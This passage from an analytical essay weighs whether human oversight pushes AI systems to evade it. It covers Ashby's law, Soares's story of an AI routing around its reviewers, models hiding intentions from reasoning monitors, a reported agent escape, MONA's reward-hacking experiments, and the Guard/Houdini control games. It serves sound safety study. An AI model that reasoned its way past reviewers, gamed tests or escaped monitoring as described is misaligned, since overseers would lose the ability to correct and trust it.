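The obedience simulations by Milli and colleagues give some support to the idea that an AI learns from interventions to rely on people less. The robot followed fewer orders as it learned from them, so each order reduced the effect of later ones. But it was learning what the person wanted as well as how often they made mistakes, and the more it knew, the less it could learn from each new order. This effect should make g shrink over time.

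Corrections are also only a small part of what a language model learns about people. A model that has read millions of examples of human error will learn little about people in general from ten more refusals by a reviewer, though it may learn a lot about that reviewer. An AI therefore learns less about human limits from oversight when it can learn more about them from other sources.

The claim about tighter rules depends on how quickly the best permitted plan improves as the rule loosens. Suppose a reviewer limits the length of code changes, and the best plans have these invented values:

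| Limit in lines | Value of the best permitted plan | Gain from 100 more lines |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90 | 5 |
| 200 | 80 | 10 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 |

Each tightening here doubles what the assistant would gain by getting round the limit unnoticed, but whether it tries also depends on the chance of being caught. With a 200-line limit, say an extra 100 lines would earn the assistant 10 points if nobody notices, and being caught would lose it 20. If the chance of being caught is 30%, an assistant that cares only about its score gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average by breaking the limit. If the limit falls to 100 lines and the chance of being caught stays the same, the extra 100 lines earn 20 points and the average gain rises to 8. If the chance of being caught also rises to 60%, perhaps because short changes are easier to read, breaking the limit loses 4 points on average, and the assistant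 scores higher by obeying.

A stricter rule can increase or reduce the incentive to get around it. An increase is most likely when developers tighten a rule without getting better at detecting violations.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety, which Murfet cites, comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. *Ashby Ch 11 — Requisite Variety*, a rewrite of that chapter of Ashby's 1956 book, introduces the law with a game. A player called D (for disturbance) picks a row in a table of letters. A second player, R (for regulator), sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet.

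| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get outcome a by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. If R loses column γ, it can no longer get a against row 3, and can at best limit the possible outcomes to two. With only one column, all three outcomes remain possible. In general, if no outcome appears twice in the same column, R can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below the number of D's moves divided by the number of R's moves.

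The division becomes a subtraction if we measure variety in bits, as entropy does. *The Law of Requisite Variety* states this as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety left in the outcomes. K is the variety that buffering absorbs without any response. Suppose software can fail in 256 equally likely ways (8 bits), a reviewer has eight different responses (3 bits), and automatic backups absorb 1 bit. At least 4 bits of variety remain in the outcomes, equivalent to 16 equally likely outcomes.

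A commenter on *The Queen's Dilemma* asked how this arithmetic leads to limits on human control, and guessed that Murfet saw the human as the regulator and the AI as a disturbance with more moves than the human. Murfet replied that he was thinking of Ashby's statement that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel. Ashby linked this to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which says that the amount of noise a correction channel can remove from a message is limited by the amount of information the channel can carry. Murfet imagines a world full of advanced AIs that create disturbances, where people need a correction channel large enough to cope with them.

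This worry is reasonable for permission prompts, since a reviewer who can only say yes or no sends at most one bit per decision. But Ashby's law restricts vetoes less than it seems to, because nothing happens after a refusal, whatever the AI proposed. In Ashby's table, a refusal would be a column with the same letter in every row, and R could hold the outcome steady with that column alone. One bit is therefore enough to block any number of bad plans, provided the reviewer recognises them, but not enough to steer the AI towards a particular good one.

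The law limits what a regulator can achieve with a given set of responses. It doesn't describe how the disturbances change when the regulator acts, so it can't establish that interventions reinforce the effect. If anything, it is a reason for more oversight, because new kinds of useful response increase V(R) and lower the minimum for V(E). It would support premise 5 only if each new response led the AI to develop more new behaviour than the response could handle, and this needs separate evidence.

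Murfet also mentions "reciprocal control", in which the human controls the machine while the machine controls the human. Ashby's game fits this too if the rows are the human's queen moves and the columns are the AI's replies. An AI with enough replies gets outcome *a* whatever the human does. This describes premise 3 well, but it implies that people would regain influence by having more kinds of move.

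### When blocking a thought leaves the reason for it

Soares makes a related argument about training an AI not to deceive. If deceiving the operators would help the AI with its objectives, he argues, that remains true even after developers train away certain deceptive thoughts. A system that is good at finding useful facts may discover this one through another line of reasoning.

He illustrates this with a deliberately fanciful story. An AI sends experiments to a human-run biology laboratory, and its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that leads towards deception. It notices that long instructions cause delays. The delays come from people reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't think about avoiding review. It can still think about delays in general, so it translates the problem into an abstract graph, with the operators as points with numbers attached, and finds that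 it should wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen small requests first. This lets the AI avoid its reviewers without having any thought that its training would block.

The AI takes the delays so seriously because its developers tried to make it ignore interruptions. They excluded cases where operators discarded its instructions from its training, so it never learned that this happens and is harmless. From the delays it remembers, it infers a small but intolerable risk of locking up the laboratory for 200 years. Learning methods that ignore overrides could therefore fail if the AI can infer from other evidence that something is slowing it down.

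The story also shows how an intervention might strengthen the effect. When the AI's thoughts keep getting blocked, another part of the AI treats this as a fault and looks for a way round it. This is what Murfet meant by control systems that look like errors. However, the AI in the story does better by deceiving its operators, so its objectives already differ from theirs. Soares's main claim is also weaker than premise 5, because it implies that the reason for getting round oversight survives each new block, not that each block strengthens it.

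Mark Xu, an alignment researcher who commented on a draft, asked why the AI would translate the problem into a graph instead of doing something more mundane. Soares agreed the question was fair. He claims only that any set of thinking tools powerful enough for difficult science can be combined in ways nobody trained against, not that real AIs will think like this.

Soares sees two solutions. Developers could understand the AI well enough to ensure that it never combines its thoughts in this way, which he considers very hard, or they could arrange things so that deceiving the operators really wouldn't help. For Murfet's aligned AI, the corresponding fact is that human input makes the results worse. Developers could make this less true by having a translator make good plans checkable, or by giving the AI an objective that rewards human power. Either would reduce the AI's reason to weaken oversight,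 instead of blocking one way of doing it.

### Training against a monitor

In 2025, OpenAI reported that training models against a monitor of their reasoning had led the models to hide their intentions. This is the best real example of an intervention that makes later oversight harder. The monitor becomes less informative because developers use it to decide what to reward. *MONA* compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

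OpenAI has responded by continuing to monitor the reasoning but no longer rewarding it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports on reinforcement learning guidelines the company published on 29 September 2026. Under one guideline, automated graders, which score a model's work during training, should not see its step-by-step reasoning. The model then gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent, but developers lose a way to correct reasoning they dislike.

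The effect may be small when the pressure is light. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined OpenAI's report that graders had accidentally seen models' reasoning during some of its training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but needs extra computing power, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

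These results suggest that g depends more on how developers use oversight than on how much they have. Rewarding a model for what a monitor sees gives it a reason to hide things, but reading more of its reasoning does not necessarily do so.

### When people respond with more oversight

In 2026, OpenAI responded to a loss of control over its agents by intervening much more. In July, the agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*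 (2026).

In the feedback model, b was clearly above zero here, but the new oversight seems to have restored some control. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had reached Hugging Face's systems. In September, a model in training got onto the live internet through a misconfigured network service. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

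If those reports are right, a was negative, at least in the short term. But the reports come from the company whose safeguards failed, and a replay can't show how agents would have behaved if they had learned to expect the new monitor. The agents also weren't aligned, so the case shows how people respond to losing control, but not whether an aligned AI would respond to them in the way premise 5 requires.

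OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new oversight requirements slow the release of models. The delay gives developers a reason to relax oversight later, even if the AI does nothing to weaken it.

In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers missed more of the dangerous commands as a session went on. If a company responded to the missed commands by adding more prompts, it might tire its users further and make them miss even more. The AI would play no part in this feedback loop, so a study of premise 5 would have to separate it from any effect that does involve the AI.

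### Optimising one step at a time

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed the method in *MONA* for cases where overseers can't tell that a plan is bad. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what it leads to later. Their method replaces those later rewards with the overseer's approval, which must not depend on what happens after the action.

Boxing in the queen takes several moves and helps only later. In ordinary training, the eventual win would reward the earlier moves. With MONA, each move would receive only its immediate reward and the human's approval. A human who saw the move's purpose and disliked it would rate the move lower, and one who didn't see the purpose would have no reason to rate it higher. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence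 the approval of its current action, for example by making a bad action sound good.

#### The experiments

They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, two of which used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and the program passed them, but not on whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor programs could pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on the thorough tests, which measured the performance developers wanted.

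The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then decided from the rewritten version alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

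This experiment is weak evidence that oversight caused the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training, so the monitor may have had little to do with the hiding.

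In the third task, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected that it had done so. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent did not block the camera. But when the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all. This would tempt developers with a poor overseer to allow longer planning, which makes the agent more likely to learn to block the camera.

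#### What the method gives up

The best-known example of what MONA might lose is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because nobody would have approved it in advance. Agents trained with MONA could still surpass people, since recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. In theory, MONA would lose nothing if the overseer's approval were perfect, but no overseer is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and fix.

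MONA lowers *a*, because the AI gains nothing from earlier steps that reduce people's influence later. This is more than a delay, since it doesn't depend on the overseer noticing the plan. But MONA incurs the full loss in premise 2, and that loss grows as the AI's best plans become harder for people to understand. Developers can recover some of the loss by letting the agent optimise over more steps or by basing approval on results. In the loan task, the agent again learned to pass on nationality when approval was based on results. MONA therefore lowers *g* only as long as developers don't loosen it, and a competitor's better results would make loosening it more tempting.

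### Stronger overseers

The alternative is to make overseers better at judging plans, so that they rule out fewer good ones. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Other methods break a task into parts that people can check, or use AI to help with the checking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes *recursive reward modelling* as training models to predict human preferences and using them to give feedback to other models, so that increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly capable AIs.

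A better overseer should lower g, because an AI gains nothing by avoiding sound corrections. The improvement lasts only if overseers keep up with the AI. Engels and colleagues studied this with games between language models, in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. They rated the models' skill at each game using Elo scores, the system used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

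1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H and G are the two players' scores. A Houdini that is 400 points ahead therefore leaves the Guard with a chance of about 9%. As a measure of general ability, the researchers used separate Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each succeed together only 64% of the time. With the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

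| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Success fell further as the gap widened. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the result for debate is less encouraging than it looks.

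The numbers are projections from fitted lines, and some of them may be far off. The projected 10% success rate for the overseer in the code game seems inconsistent with the results, because even the strongest Houdinis barely won more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The researchers also instructed the models to defeat oversight, so the games don't show whether an aligned AI would reduce its overseer's influence. The researchers didn't test splitting a task into parts.

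How skill grows matters more for g than the exact percentages do. In debate, judges improved with general ability, while debaters' success at misleading them stayed about the same. Guards also gained more than Houdinis in Mafia and the wargames. On tasks like these, developers could keep g low by using each new generation of models as overseers. In the code game, Houdinis gained more than Guards, though mainly because stronger models more often wrote a flaw that worked, rather than because they hid it better. On tasks where Houdinis gain more, better overseers would only delay the effect, because each new generation would widen the gap again.

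Even when nested oversight works, the person at the start of the chain checks only the weakest model and relies on the other models for the rest. With five steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 59% of the time. An extra step helps only if it makes the others reliable enough to compensate for its own chance of failure. Engels and colleagues found that a single step is best when the Houdini has the advantage over a Guard of equal general ability. In that case, adding layers makes success less likely, even if the AI doesn't change its behaviour in response.
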